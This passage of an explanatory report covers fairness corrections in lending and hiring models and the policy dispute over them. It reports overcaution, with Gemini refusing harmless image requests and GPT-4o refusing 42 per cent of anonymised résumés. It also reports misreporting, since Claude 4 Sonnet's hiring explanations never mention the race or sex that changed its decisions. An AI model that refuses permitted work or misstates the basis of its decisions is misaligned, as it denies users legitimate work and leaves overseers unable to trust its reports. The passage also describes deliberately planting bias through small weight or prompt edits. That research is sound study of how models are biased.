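Each model makes 420 wrong decisions, but the alternative reduces the gap in selection rates from 30 to 16 points. It also creates a gap in true positive rates, which were 70 per cent in both groups and are now 60 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. A developer who searches for the smallest gap on one measure can easily widen the gap on another.

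Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when equal selection rates must come at a cost. In the simplest version of their formula, a model's usefulness is its overall true positive rate minus its overall false positive rate. Selection rates can be equal without any loss of usefulness up to

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+}, \frac{n_B}{n_-}\right)(p_A - p_B),$$

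where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates. For the lender,

$$U^* = 1 - \frac{1000}{1300} \times 0.3 \approx 0.77.$$

The lender's original model scores only 0.54, so an equally useful set of decisions with no gap must exist. This refutes the argument that different base rates alone make a trade-off unavoidable. But the lender still has no model it can use, because the decisions that reach 0.77 approve every good borrower and 300 defaulters in B, and nobody could pick those people without already knowing who would repay.

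A more practical approach is to train many models with small random differences, discard any that aren't accurate enough and choose the one with the smallest gap. For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, at an estimated computing cost of $165. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models of the same type, while their accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points.

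A company could keep training models indefinitely, so Hays and colleagues developed a rule for when to stop. After each model, the rule estimates the most that one more is likely to reduce the gap, and the company stops when that reduction is no longer worth the cost of training. The gains shrink quickly. If the models are independent draws, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of beating all of the first 60. In the experiments, each additional model after about 60 reduced the gap by only hundredths of a per cent on average.

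The experiments probably overstate what a large lender would gain from retraining alone. Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records, and models trained on hundreds of thousands should vary less from one retraining to the next. A lender could still find better alternatives by changing the inputs or the type of model.

The chosen model's gap will also tend to look smaller than it is, because the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck. Laufer and colleagues tested this by retraining a model up to 100 times on census data, choosing the version with the smallest gap and measuring it again on new data. On average, the gap shrank and the model remained as useful. But the more versions they trained, the less likely they were to choose the one that was actually best.

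A chance result could also mislead a court, because someone suing a company could search through models until one looked better on the applicants the company had already assessed. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that courts ask whether the alternative model could reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants.

### What US lenders actually do

This kind of search uses protected traits to compare finished models, but not to make decisions about applicants. Some engineers interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues said their legal departments were comfortable with this. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

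Most used drop-one analysis, a much weaker method in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. This can work for a simple model, but in a complex one the remaining inputs may carry the same information as the one removed. Several of the people interviewed considered the method outdated, but their firms kept it because they feared that any use of race in building a model could count as disparate treatment. The researchers disagree with that reading of the law.

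The same fear has led many firms to keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but couldn't see the test results, so they didn't know what to fix. Another firm gave its developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, in case they worked out applicants' race from repeated runs.

Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' race on record, so they estimate it from surname and address. Mistakes in these estimates can hide a gap. If the lender in the example classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, it would measure the 30-point gap in selection rates as 18 points. These estimates are also little help with other traits, such as disability.

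A lender that finds a fairer model may not adopt it. Executives make that decision, and some firms accept no loss of performance. One vendor found this inconsistent, because firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they retrain it. Several interviewees said that their firms did the work mainly because of government examinations, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Since the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact.

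## Correcting language models

A lender can correct its model by moving a cut-off, because the model produces one score for one purpose. A language model may rate a résumé in one conversation and suggest a salary in the next, so it has no single cut-off to move. Its developer can change the text it learns from, its later training or the calculations inside it. An employer who pays to use someone else's model can usually change only the prompt.

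### Choosing the training text

Before training, a developer can delete documents from the training text or change how often words appear together. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 90 of 100 passages and "he" follows it in the other 10, the developer can add a copy of each passage with the pronouns swapped. "She" and "he" then each appear 100 times, so training on these passages doesn't favor either pronoun.

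Deleting documents works less well than swapping words. A filter can remove pages that contain slurs, but most of the association between nurses and women comes from inoffensive sentences. Swapping only changes the words on the developer's list, so if the list includes "she" but not "Emily", the name keeps its old associations. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem either. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that models with more training data showed less stereotyping when asked about it directly and more when tested indirectly.

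The same choices arise in post-training, when the model learns from example conversations. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) counted how often gender, race and disability come up in 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Gender came up in 5.8 per cent, race in 5.1 per cent and disability in 4.6 per cent. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race.

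The models' hiring choices fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training, using résumés that stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. But it is unproven that the imbalance caused the difference, because nobody has retrained Olmo on a balanced set of examples.

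The multiples also make the changes seem larger than they are. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Afterwards they gave each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. The advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew only a little faster than the weight on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew more slowly. Given a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, the post-trained models would pick the woman about 53 per cent of the time.

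### Preference training and written principles

Preference training can suppress openly stated stereotypes but leave unequal decisions in place, because the inequality isn't visible in any one answer. A rater who compares two assessments of Emily's résumé doesn't see the score the model would have given the same résumé with Greg's name on it. A developer could score both versions together and reward the model when the scores match, but would have to do this for every task where discrimination matters.

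Developers can replace some of the raters with the model itself, guided by written principles. Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced this method as Constitutional AI in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, and the model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of them and rewrites it. The model is then trained to produce the rewritten version directly. It can also use the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices become the data for preference training. A developer can therefore change the model's values by editing the list instead of briefing thousands of raters.

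Self-criticism, like human rating, can miss discrimination that shows only when responses are compared. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of the model's explanations mentioned either. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government.

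No experiment has isolated how much training a model on written principles reduces hiring gaps. Anthropic pioneered this method, and its model Claude still showed a gap, so the principles evidently don't guarantee equal decisions, though the gap might have been larger without them.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest correction is to instruct the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters, and it leaves them unchanged. In hiring, the instruction is one more piece of text that influences the output, along with the résumé, the job advertisement and the applicant's name.

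Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. One explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In a simple test with only a résumé, the instructions kept racial gaps to about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

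Meta's page contained phrases about people from all backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted those phrases. A description of Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an instruction in Japanese. They converted 60 résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and presented each under twelve men's and twelve women's names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored every version for a senior and a junior role under three conditions, for a total of 43,200 requests. Women had an advantage of 0.16 points, which appeared for doctors, nurses, finance managers and secretaries, and in all five models, although it wasn't statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

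The researchers instructed the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name, but the average advantage was still 0.14 points. In the main statistical analysis, the instruction reduced the gap by 0.02 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02. The instruction clearly failed to remove the gap, although it may have removed as much as two-fifths of it. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

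Other studies published in 2026 also found that prompts are unreliable. Keita and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a senior expert with fairness training widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others. GPT-3.5's hiring rates did not differ significantly between candidates with different pronouns until Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about upholding diversity, equity and inclusion. The rates then differed by far more than chance could explain. Asking for reasons also made the older models in that study 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire any given candidate.

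*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking 18 newer models for a short reason before answering raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points in head-to-head comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse.

Longer reasoning has had better results in some models. Apsel and Jones tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), using a word-association test scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotype. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59 with its reasoning mode off and 0.18 with it on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, but reasoning may not account for the whole difference because these are different models. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a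 sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap that Meta's description had created, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

A user can also question a model about its answer. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), the researcher asked ChatGPT the question in the title after it had produced biased word associations, and its reply identified the bias. This could help someone discussing one decision with a chatbot. It is less useful to an employer who screens thousands of applicants automatically, unless the employer builds a follow-up question into the process and checks that the decisions improve.

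A more basic problem is that telling a model to be fair relies on the model's implicit understanding of bias, as *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out. The employer hasn't specified what must stay the same when a candidate's race changes, and the model can still use the candidate's name.

### Removing names before the model sees them

An employer can instead remove the name from a résumé. Hoffstedde and colleagues ran the résumés through OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a separate program that finds personal details. It replaced every name with a placeholder, and the women's advantage fell to almost nothing.

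The filter was almost bound to close the gap between men's and women's scores, because the two versions differed only in the name. Once the name was removed, the prompts were identical, and any remaining difference in scores was noise. Removing names did not raise or lower scores in general, but GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave it out of the analysis. An employer who combined the filter with GPT-4o without testing them together would have lost a similar share of its assessments.

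Real résumés differ in more than names. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities typical of different groups. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details, mostly from the languages, and could identify sex from activities and hobbies. They tended to rank Chinese and white candidates highest and Malay and Indian candidates lowest, so gaps found in American tests may not run in the same direction elsewhere.

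Some of the added details might be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club, which suggests technical interest. But when the researchers changed only the languages, for jobs that didn't require any particular one, all four models they tested still chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. An employer could delete languages too, but would then miss applicants who can serve Tamil-speaking customers.

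University affiliations pose the same problem in the United States. Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership of one of four universities' alumni networks. The open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

### Editing the model's activations

A language model represents words as lists of numbers called activations, which each layer of the model updates. A developer with access to the activations can look for the part that varies with race and neutralise it while the model runs, without removing people's names from the prompt or changing the model's parameters.

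Karvonen and Marks first ran two sets of invented texts through the model, one with cues to white people and one with cues to Black people. At each layer they averaged the activations for each set, giving two lists, $r_W$ and $r_B$. The difference between them is the direction in which race moves the activations. The researchers divided each number in it by that number's usual spread, $\sigma$, so that the most variable numbers wouldn't dominate:

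$$d = \frac{r_W - r_B}{\sigma}.$$

They then rescaled $d$ to length 1, which gives the direction $u$. The next step was to find how far each group's average lies along that direction and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_W \cdot u + r_B \cdot u).$$

When the model reads a new résumé, the edit moves every activation $v$ to the midpoint along $u$ and leaves the rest of it alone:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

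Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the average white text lies at 7 along this direction and the average Black text at 3, then $b = 5$. An applicant whose activation is (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.8, 3.4), which lies at 5. An applicant who started at 3 would also end up at 5. Anything the model encoded at right angles to $u$, such as experience, would be unchanged.

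A simpler version moves everyone to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, that would leave (0.8, −0.6), which is far from both groups and perhaps from anything the model normally handles. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

The midpoint version worked much better than instructions. Before editing, the open models had racial gaps of up to 11 points with Meta's description. Afterward, the gaps were typically below 1 point and never above 2.5. The researchers found the directions for race and sex in short invented texts, yet the edit also worked on real résumés and reduced the gap between universities, which is good evidence that it affected something more general than a list of names. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan had only halved the bias and transferred poorly between prompts.

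The table shows the effect on scores in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and on the share of candidates accepted when the prompt included realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
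| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Removing bias can't easily explain so large a rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. The largest gaps they report between groups are about 12 points, so raising every group to the acceptance rate of the most favoured would raise the average by less than 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, so an employer who applied it would need to check the model's hiring standards.

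The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using GPT or Claude doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two sexes. Each additional trait would need its own texts and directions, and the labels would be harder to choose for disability, because it covers very different conditions.

### Why a model can pass direct questions and still decide unequally

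A model trained to reject stereotypes can easily detect one in a direct question, such as whether Black people are more likely to be guilty. A résumé states no stereotype, so the model can judge an applicant partly by name without doing anything it was trained to avoid.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In one test, they asked the model directly whether it agreed that "black" goes with words such as "revolver". In another, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words. Post-training reduced stereotyped answers to the direct questions from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But on the matching task, where 50 per cent would mean no bias in either direction, stereotyped answers rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

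According to the researchers, the trained model interprets "black" and "white" as colours in the matching task, so its caution about race is not triggered. Tests of the activations in a smaller Llama model support this. If so, the 91.4 per cent may reveal little about how the model treats Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5 per cent, a lean in the opposite direction.

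Sun and colleagues reduced the bias by making the smaller model represent race more clearly. They replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a phrase that was plainly about race, and stereotyped matches fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Karvonen and Marks's edit does the opposite, yet both can work. In the matching task, the model did not register the words' racial meaning and so did not avoid stereotypes, while in the hiring task it inferred race from the name, which affected its decision.

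A model can also make equal decisions while still representing race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model treated Black and white applicants alike, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew through most of the layers. By adding a multiple of that difference back in at a middle layer, the researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds.

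This shows that the model could use the information, but not that it would do so with an ordinary application, because the smallest push in the experiment was five times the average difference between the two groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent* (2026) changed models' hiring rates by pushing their activations along a direction that represents expertise, but found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. An auditor can find a possible weakness by looking inside a model, but has to examine its decisions to establish that it discriminates.

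### The same tools for other values

A developer can use the same methods to install any other value, or to create a bias. Tripathy and Buckmann trained Gemma to discriminate consistently by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of the model's roughly 12 billion numbers, all in a single layer. They also had another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly until applicants with Black names did worse, although the prompt never included an instruction to produce a biased result.

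A correction aimed at race can also shift a model's politics. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an attempt to make Llama represent American voters more fairly when it predicts how they will vote. The researchers found the direction in the model's activations that separated white voters from Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and added it at different strengths. In a trial on 200 voters, the share predicted to vote Democratic rose from 58 per cent to 65 at the lowest strength, 73 at twice that strength and 99 at four times. The researchers used the lowest strength because higher ones made the model predict a Democratic vote for nearly everyone and made its answers less fluent.

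Both political sides care about these methods because someone who wants a model to treat Black applicants fairly would use the same tools as someone who thinks developers have already pushed models too far to the left. Each could describe the other's changes as embedding an ideology. The second group's best-known example is Google's pictures of historical figures. A regulator who knew only that a developer had rewritten its principles or edited a direction inside the model could not tell whether the change removed a bias or added one. The regulator would have to compare the model's answers before and after the change.

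## Whether correction makes models less accurate, and how it overshoots

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) objected to companies that distort a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and said Colorado's AI law appeared to force them to do so. Consumer advocates replied that removing bias makes models more accurate.

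Correction has different effects in different situations, so each side can point to real examples. Sometimes the bias is an error, and removing it makes the model more accurate. Sometimes the developer can find another model that is just as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups. But a fairness requirement can also reduce accuracy, and correcting the answer to a factual question can turn a true answer into a false one.

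### When the bias is an error

The hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness is the best-known case in which correction brought a model closer to the truth. Property tax is a much larger case, although the problem there was inaccurate estimates of the right target. US counties tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, an estimate of its sale price. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared assessments with actual prices in 26 million sales.

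Assessors who know little about a home tend to value it too close to the local average. Suppose one house is worth $100,000 and another $300,000, and the assessor values them at $140,000 and $260,000. Under a 1 per cent property tax, the first owner pays 1.4 per cent of the home's true value and the second pays 0.87 per cent. If better data moved the estimates to $110,000 and $290,000, both errors would shrink and the owners would pay 1.1 and 0.97 per cent. Non-white Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes, so they bear more of the overcharge.

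For 1,619 counties, the researchers trained a model to predict sale prices from the existing assessment and the date of sale. They then added public census data about each neighbourhood, leaving out race. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a fairer tax. If models $A$ and $B$ have the same average error, then on one common measure the gain in fairness from switching to $B$ is proportional to

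$$(Var_B - Var_A) - (MSE_B - MSE_A),$$

where $Var$ is how widely the estimates spread and $MSE$ is the mean squared error. A more accurate model is therefore fairer unless its estimates are also much more bunched together. Appeals show how accuracy and fairness can part company. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Their successful appeals can correct real overestimates, but they also shift the tax burden towards cheaper homes.

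Smith and colleagues judge fairness by comparing property tax assessments with true prices, so perfectly accurate assessments would be perfectly fair by this measure. But even perfect predictions can fail a test of equal selection rates, so the property tax results can't show whether correcting lending or hiring models makes them less accurate.

### When a fairer model is just as accurate

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested corrections to models for four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for 1,000 school fundraising appeals. Without correction, the models missed a larger share of the cases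 that needed help in some groups than in others. In Kansas, the true positive rate, which is the share of such cases the model identified, was 50 per cent higher for white people than for others.

The researchers gave each group its own cut-off so that the true positive rates matched, kept the number selected the same, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

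The loss of accuracy can be this small because people just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same predicted risk. If the Kansas programme replaced 40 people who had a 50 per cent risk with 40 who had a 47 per cent risk, its list of 500 would contain on average 1.2 fewer people who went on to be jailed, and precision would fall by 0.24 percentage points. The loss grows as the correction reaches further down the ranking. Separate cut-offs also risk disparate treatment.

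Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ran open-source debiasing software on credit card lenders' scoring models (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025). For most of the models, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce racial gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. The Bureau gave no figures and told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, so this is better evidence that fairer models exist than of how much they would help.

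Lenders and their critics also disagree about what counts as "comparable". In 2020, the online lending platform Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model, but the project ended in an impasse, according to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The firm found that Black applicants had lower approval rates, and it identified an alternative model that it thought was probably viable. It recommended accepting a fairer model whose accuracy was likely to fall within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart replied that this would compromise accuracy too much. The firm warned that if lenders insisted on exactly equal performance, they might rarely or never adopt a fairer model.

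Both standards have a weakness. Suppose the existing model is right about 80 per cent of 10,000 loans, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.8 points either side. An alternative that is right about 79.3 per cent falls within that range. But if the models disagree about only 220 loans, and the existing one is right about 145 of them, the difference of 0.7 points has an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.0, so the alternative is less accurate. Under a rule of exact equality, a lender would reject a model for one extra error in 10,000 loans. The lender could avoid both problems by comparing the models on the same loans and deciding beforehand how much accuracy it would accept losing.

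### When the constraint costs accuracy

Some corrections make models much less accurate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets separate cut-offs for each group. On data about law students, the tool reduced the racial gap in predicted bar exam passes by 96 to 97 per cent for three types of model. Two of them lost 15.9 and 14.8 percentage points of accuracy, while the third lost only 1.0.

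These figures probably overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy, because the experiment added a fairness constraint and also set the tool to optimize balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight even if one is much rarer. The study did not test the second change by itself. *BiasGuard* (2025) reports an accuracy loss of only 0.63 per cent for Threshold Optimizer and 0.09 per cent for its own method, so a developer can't assume that a loss measured on one dataset will apply to another.

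A model can also have a small gap between groups and still predict badly. On data from the lender Lending Club, an uncorrected model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 per cent overall. The actual default rate was 20 per cent. A lender that relied on these predictions would turn away many people who would have repaid.

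Correction can overshoot when the original gap is small. For agricultural loans, correction raised the largest difference in predicted default rates between types of business from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The gap widened in three of the study's four tests where it had started below 5 points. Those four tests used only two datasets, and the result depends on how the gap is measured. The predicted default rate for agricultural loans rose from about 2 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent, so the ratio between the rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1 even though the difference in points grew.

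An average loss of accuracy doesn't show who is affected. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that correcting models that use tabular data tends to lower selection rates and true positive rates for the favoured group and raise them for the other. In lending, correction can also hurt the lender and borrowers who take loans they can't repay. Meursault and co-authors found, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that separate cut-offs for poorer neighbourhoods narrowed the gap with other neighbourhoods but classed more defaulters as good risks. The trade-off improved when lenders adopted better models at the same time.

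### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes where they did not belong. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to generate images of white people. An opinion article in the student newspaper Old Gold & Black also mentions images of American Founding Fathers as Latino and Black men.

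Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

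He gave two causes. Google's tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as sensitive. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's parameters or only its instructions. Google promised extensive testing before it turned images of people back on.

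The two failures were wrong for different reasons. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is historically inaccurate. Refusing to draw a white veterinarian treats people differently because of race if Gemini would draw a Black one, even though the refusal contains no factual error. A paired test could have detected the refusals but not the historical errors, because a model that mixed ethnicities in every picture would treat all groups alike.

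### Recognising when groups differ

Most tests of fairness in language models reward giving the same answer for every group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of these tests and found that a model could do well on 32 without recognising any difference between groups. They define difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. For example, a synagogue in the United States is allowed to restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although most employers cannot legally consider religion when hiring.

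The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. A model gets two scores. If $A$ is the number of real differences it identifies correctly, and $F$ is the number of times it claims a difference where there is none, then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

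A model that identifies 600 of the 1,000 real differences and wrongly reports 200 others scores 0.6 for difference awareness, the share of real differences it finds, and 0.75 for the share of its reported differences that are real. Random guessing would score about a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" would score zero for difference awareness.

Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on established fairness tests, with at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models were better at not inventing differences between groups, but no better at identifying real ones.

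Wang, Phan and colleagues then added four common debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer that neither sex was overrepresented after the prompt told it to be fair. Questions about asylum were an exception, perhaps because the instructions made the models more willing to grant a claim to one group than to deny both. Prompts that encouraged the models to distinguish between groups made them claim more differences that didn't exist.

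Only part of this drop is lost accuracy. Four of the question sets have factual answers, such as the share of Christians in two countries, but the other four depend on values. One of those asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into certain occupations, and support for affirmative action is scored as correct where a group is underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would score those answers the other way. The instructions did make the factual answers less accurate, but they had a much larger effect on the value questions, which account for most of the drop.

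Models may be able to recognize relevant differences even when their answers ignore them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they default to equal treatment because it is easier than finding a difference and working out whether it matters. Its prompt has the model identify relevant differences before deciding. Across four sets of questions and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision straight away. If the explanation is right, a developer could avoid some overcorrection without retraining.

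### What "accurate" can mean

A prediction is accurate if it matches what happened, but someone has to choose which outcome to predict and how to count mistakes. In the Lending Club data, a model that predicted everyone would repay would be right 80 per cent of the time and would identify no defaulters.

A hiring recommendation is harder to check, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Some errors are still certain. Suppose a model gives the same résumé scores of $a$ and $b$ under two names, and the name has no bearing on the job. If the right score is $t$ and the average of the two scores is $m$, the mean squared error is

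$$\frac{(a-t)^2+(b-t)^2}{2} = (m-t)^2 + \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2.$$

Giving both versions the average score removes the last term, so the error must fall, even if nobody knows what $t$ is. With scores of 80 and 78 and a right score of 81, it falls from 5 to 4. But equal scores are not always more accurate. Giving both versions 78 would raise the error to 9.

For a generated picture, accuracy depends on the request. No single ethnicity is correct for "a person walking a dog", so a developer might reasonably aim for the ethnic mix of the user's country, the mix of the world or simply some variety. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" leaves the developer much less choice.

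A contested question may have no correct answer against which to measure a model's accuracy. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one added Albert Einstein and the other two added Henry Ford. No record could show that Einstein belonged on the list instead of Ford, though one could show that a chatbot had a date in Ford's life wrong.

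### Which cases fit the FTC's argument and which fit its critics'

The FTC's test for accuracy, as quoted by ZwillGen, is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective", not how often the system makes errors. The proposal excuses hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, as technological limitations. It also lets companies pursue other objectives if they disclose them clearly. A company could therefore sell a model that makes many mistakes, as long as it did not deliberately make the model worse and hide that.

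The National Consumer Law Center takes the opposite position. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, its director of racial justice advocacy says that testing systems and removing bias make them "more accurate, not less". A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers value accuracy, but argued that models are not inherently unbiased. ZwillGen similarly argues that a model has no natural, neutral state for developers to corrupt, because every version results from their choices. That is true, but some choices produce more false answers than others.

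ZwillGen also overstates the success of correction when it says face recognition now works equally well across demographic groups. In its tests, NIST still finds more false matches for women and for African and Asian faces.

The advocates are right that removing bias improves accuracy in the cases of the hospital program, the property assessments and the penalty for a name on a résumé, because the bias there was an error. Where a lender can find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, the FTC's objection fails because accuracy doesn't fall, but it doesn't improve as the advocates claim either. The law student data fit the FTC's premise better, since requiring equal selection rates made the predictions worse. Even then, a lender that asks for such a constraint isn't deceived, because it knows what it is getting.

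The FTC's argument fits best where a correction makes a model's output factually wrong, as in Gemini's pictures and the answers about women's occupations. But Google did not intend to produce false history, and it attributed its tuning to the variety of its users, not to a state law.

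## The US federal purchasing rule, and how political slant is measured

President Trump cited Gemini's pictures, without naming Google, as a reason to change what the federal government buys. His Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order contains no test for neutrality, and tests devised by companies and journalists can give very different impressions of the same developer's models.

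### What the order requires

The order binds the heads of executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It places no duty on developers that don't sell to these bodies, and Trump wrote that the government should be reluctant to regulate how models work when they are sold to private customers. Agencies apply the order through their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

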